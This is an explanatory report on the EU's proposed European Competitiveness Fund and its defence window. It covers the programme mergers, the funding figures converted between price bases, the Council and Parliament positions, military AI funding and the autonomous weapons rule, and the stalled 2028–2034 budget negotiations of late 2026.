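SAFE can pay out until 2030, but the EDF and EDIP are funded only until the end of 2027. On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed to continue their work through the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), part of a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028–2034. All 27 governments must agree on that budget, and Parliament must consent. The ECF also needs its own regulation, on which Parliament and the Council have equal say.

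### One fund for fourteen programmes

The ECF would take over activities from 14 programmes. Four are for defence: the EDF, EDIP, and the two emergency instruments of 2023, ASAP and EDIRPA. The others include the EU's space, health, digital and environmental programmes. Horizon Europe is also among the 14, but would remain a separate programme with close links to the fund.

In its *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025), the European Commission argues that the EU spreads its money over too many overlapping programmes. Many support similar projects but set different requirements, so applicants find it hard to combine them. The fund would have a single rulebook and four parts, called policy windows, one of which would cover resilience, security, defence industry and space.

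The proposal would repeal the EDF regulation and amend the EDIP regulation. Defence research would continue as a "specific programme" inside the ECF. Under Article 182 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU carries out its research framework, Horizon Europe, through specific programmes with their own detailed rules. Defence research would therefore belong to Horizon Europe in law but follow the rules in the ECF regulation.

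### What would change for an applicant

A company developing a ground robot that finds mines would today apply to the EDF for help with the prototype and to EDIP for help with the production line, under different rules and funding rates. If it wanted an investor rather than a grant, it might turn to EDIP's equity fund. Under the ECF, it would use one gateway for all of these, and the Commission could support it from research to manufacturing with grants, loans, equity or guarantees.

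The company would still face different rules at different stages. The preamble to the Council's version of the law, *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), gives the defence research programme its own rules within the regulation. A single gateway also doesn't guarantee that a project with a research grant will later win production funding.

Merging the programmes could leave less money for defence research. The EDF regulation reserves its budget for defence research and development, apart from transfers. In the ECF, research would share a window with weapons production, satellites and raw materials. Unless the final law reserves an amount for each, the yearly or multiannual work programmes will divide the money, and urgent ammunition orders could take funds from research that needs a decade to produce results.

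### What the totals include

The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for the ECF, of which €125.2 billion would go to the window that includes defence, according to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*. Both figures are in current prices, so they include expected inflation.

The Commission has also advertised €131 billion for defence, security and space. Defence research under Horizon Europe may explain the difference between this figure and the €125.2 billion. *EU Military Spending Factsheet 2* (2026), by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, lists €6.44 billion for this research separately, which would bring the total to about €131.6 billion. Neither the Commission nor Stop Wapenhandel gives this explanation.

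All of these totals cover more than defence. The €125.2 billion must also pay for space, critical raw materials and civil security, and the breakdown by window gives no separate amount for defence. Stop Wapenhandel put the EU's present defence industry programmes at €12.35 billion and its space programme at €14.8 billion. The new window would be about 4.6 times as large as the two combined, but it would also have to fund more.

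Some defence money lies outside the window. A June 2026 draft of the budget lists €15.1 billion for military mobility, which means adapting roads, railways and bridges for armies to use. It also lists €27.1 billion for the European Peace Facility, a security and defence fund that member states finance directly, outside the EU budget. Both sums are in 2025 prices. The part of the budget for regions and farms also includes strengthening defence among its aims.

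### How to read the June 2026 draft

Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drew up that draft as a negotiating box, a text that sets out a possible deal with unsettled figures in square brackets. The Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026) lists €106.1 billion for the window that includes defence. This June figure is in 2025 prices, which exclude later inflation, so the 15% difference from €125.2 billion overstates any cut.

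Comparing them requires converting the Commission's figure to 2025 prices. At 2% annual inflation, something that costs €1 in 2025 will cost about €1.06 in 2028 and €1.20 in 2034. If the EU spends the same amount in real terms each year, the average over the seven years is about €1.127. Dividing €125.2 billion by 1.127 gives about €111 billion, so the real cut is a little under 5%.

The table applies the same conversion to the whole fund. The Commission's amount for general objectives is the total minus the four windows.

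| Part of the ECF | Commission, current prices (€ billion) | Commission, converted to 2025 prices (€ billion) | June 2026 draft, 2025 prices (€ billion) | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, security, defence industry and space | 125.2 | 111.1 | 106.1 | −4.5% |
| Digital leadership | 51.5 | 45.7 | 43.6 | −4.6% |
| Clean transition | 26.2 | 23.2 | 22.3 | −4.3% |
| Health, biotechnology and agriculture | 20.4 | 18.1 | 17.2 | −4.8% |
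| General objectives | 11.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | about 0 |
| **Total** | **234.3** | **207.9** | **199.0** | **−4.3%** |

Cyprus trimmed the four windows almost equally, so it neither protected defence nor singled it out for a larger cut. The percentages would shift slightly if the EU spent more in some years than in others.

The draft would also let the EU depart from a programme's planned total by up to 20% over the seven years. For the ECF, that is about €40 billion in either direction, far more than the cut. The 20% is also in brackets, and the draft does not bind any government.

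### Council and Parliament positions

On 16 June 2026 the Council agreed a partial position on the ECF regulation. It covers how the fund would work but not the funding amounts, which depend on the wider budget talks. The EU's Court of Auditors had given its opinion on the proposal in January.

The governments' main change to the defence window gives them more control over who receives the money. A cover note from the Council of the EU calls this "double comitology". Comitology is the EU's term for committees of national officials that vote on the Commission's plans. The name suggests that governments would vote on the work programme and again on the awards, much as they already do for EDIP's production grants. This would protect governments that fear the Commission might favour other countries' companies, but it could also slow a fund that the Commission wants to speed up.

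The Council also brought the defence rules closer to EDIP's. It left open how non-EU countries could join the defence and space windows, which matters to Britain after its failed talks on SAFE.

Parliament's industry committee adopted its position in November, about two months later than planned, by 61 votes to 13 with 12 abstentions. It wants €264.35 billion for the ECF, about 13% more than the Commission proposed. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) describes the committee's proposed defence programme. One part would pay for early-stage research, another for joint applied research tied to what armed forces need, and a third would combine public and private finance for defence start-ups and growing companies. The committee also wants a separate budget for critical raw materials, which would make it easier to see how much of the window is left for defence.

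The committee voted to open negotiations with governments, and the full Parliament was due to confirm that decision at its session of 23–26 November. It is unclear whether Parliament has done so.

### AI in the digital and defence windows

Neither the Commission's breakdown nor the June draft reserves an amount for military AI or autonomous systems. The Commission's introduction to the fund groups AI with digital technology, in a different window from defence. The €51.5 billion for that window has to cover broadband networks, digital skills and other needs as well as AI.

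Military AI could receive money from both windows. The ECF would absorb Digital Europe, which is already partly open to military technology. The Commission also wants to let projects combine money from different programmes if they serve the aims of more than one. A company might train image-recognition software on computers part-funded by the digital window, then install it in a drone developed with defence money. Part of the cost of the drone's AI would then be counted as digital spending.

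The Council's preamble calls for secure cross-border access to "high-performance computing, cloud, data and AI capacities". The detailed rules for the digital window would determine how far military developers could use them. If those rules are generous, the ECF could do more for military AI than the defence total suggests, but the money would be even harder to trace than under the EDF, where AI projects at least appear in the results of defence calls.

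### The future of the autonomous weapons rule

The ECF regulation would repeal the EDF regulation, which limits funding for autonomous weapons and sets rules on ethics screening. Equivalent rules will apply to new grants from 2028 only if the ECF regulation includes them.

Official summaries of the drafts don't show which wording would apply. Autonomous weapons aren't mentioned in the Commission's account of the fund's aims and legal basis, the Council's list of its most important defence amendments, or the Brussels Times report on the committee's position. These omissions are weak evidence that anyone wants to drop the rule, since a funding ban would appear in the detailed eligibility articles, which summaries often skip.

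The wording matters more in the ECF than in the earlier programmes because the fund would cover both development and production. Legislators could extend the EDF's test of human control to production, though they might also extend its exception for defensive countermeasures. They could instead apply EDIP's looser chain-of-command test to development, which is conceivable because the Council wants consistency with EDIP. A separate rule for each stage would preserve the present gap between them.

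Parliament, which pressed for the EDF's rule, has the power to insist on one again.

### Deeper cuts in the autumn

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and proposed a smaller budget in October, which governments didn't accept. António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders as president of the European Council, proposed an even smaller one on 21 November. It came to €1.78 trillion in current prices, €204 billion (about 10%) less than the Commission's proposal.

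Like the defence figures, the budget totals must be in the same prices to be comparable. The June draft's €1.73 trillion is in 2025 prices and corresponds to about €1.95 trillion in current prices. Costa's €1.78 trillion, which is in current prices, is therefore roughly €170 billion lower.

Under Costa's proposal, defence spending would still rise by 232% from the 2021–2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). That is a little over three times as much, but the euro amount depends on what Costa counted as defence. It would be about €41 billion if he started from the €12.35 billion for present defence industry programmes, or about €90 billion if he also included the space programme. The Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Costa predstavio novi prijedlog proračuna EU-a* (2026) describes the increase as covering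 defence and security together, which suggests a broader definition than defence industry alone.

The same draft would cut the Commission's proposal. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the cut to the heading for competitiveness, prosperity and security at about 16%. This heading covers the ECF, Horizon Europe, transport and energy networks, and student exchanges. The Commission had proposed €589.6 billion for it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund*, so the cut is about €94 billion. The heading makes up 30% of the Commission's proposed budget but would account for nearly half of Costa's cuts.

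If Costa cut every part of the heading equally, the window that includes defence would fall 12% from the June draft, to about €105 billion in current prices, or €93 billion in 2025 prices. He may have spared defence and cut other programmes more deeply, so this is only an illustration. Zhu and colleagues report no defence figure for the Irish draft.

### The November summit

EU leaders met on 26 November to discuss Costa's draft but ended the talks without agreement early the next morning. They disagreed on how large the budget should be and what to cut.

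Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted a smaller budget. Most of them pay more into it than they receive. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Costa's version was still too large and opposed new EU debt. But Merz also wanted the EU to put competitiveness and defence first, and the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the cuts in those areas went too far. To save money without cutting defence, these governments would have to cut more from funding for regions and farms, the largest part of the budget.

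The 17 countries in the Friends of Cohesion group, including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, oppose this. Costa's plan already cuts farm income support and regional funding below present levels, adjusted for inflation. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, refused a deal under which Italy would pay more and receive less. Poland and Romania are defending their regional funds, but both also applied for large defence loans under SAFE or sought more in its second round, so the dispute doesn't simply divide supporters of defence spending from opponents.

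French President Emmanuel Macron objected for a different reason, calling the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake" that would limit investment in European industry. Larger national contributions or new EU revenue could ease the conflict, and Costa proposed five new revenue sources. One was a 3% levy on digital services, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). Ireland objected that the levy would harm competitiveness, and Luxembourg feared American retaliation.

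Critics of military spending oppose the increase altogether. Stop Wapenhandel argues that a larger European arms industry will export more weapons outside the EU, especially as the EU loosens its rules on arms transfers. Factories built for wartime demand will need other customers if European orders fall. But national governments decide on export licences, so more production does not necessarily lead to more exports. The group's totals also overstate the military share, because they count the entire €125.2 billion window as military or militarised space funding.

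Germany made agreement harder by linking the budget to a new loan for Ukraine of up to €45 billion. Merz wanted all 27 countries to share the loan's cost, but Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to take part.

Leaders will try again to reach a deal on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants one by the end of the year so that the EU can pass the necessary laws in 2027 and start spending in January 2028. Macron has said that if there is no deal by then, France could not conclude the talks before its presidential election in April and May 2027. A new president would then take over the talks in the second half of the year. One candidate, Marine Le Pen, has promised to halve France's net contribution.

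If the EU has no new budget by 2028, the treaties extend the 2027 spending caps. But the EDF and EDIP budgets end in 2027, so the Commission would still need a new law to offer further defence grants.
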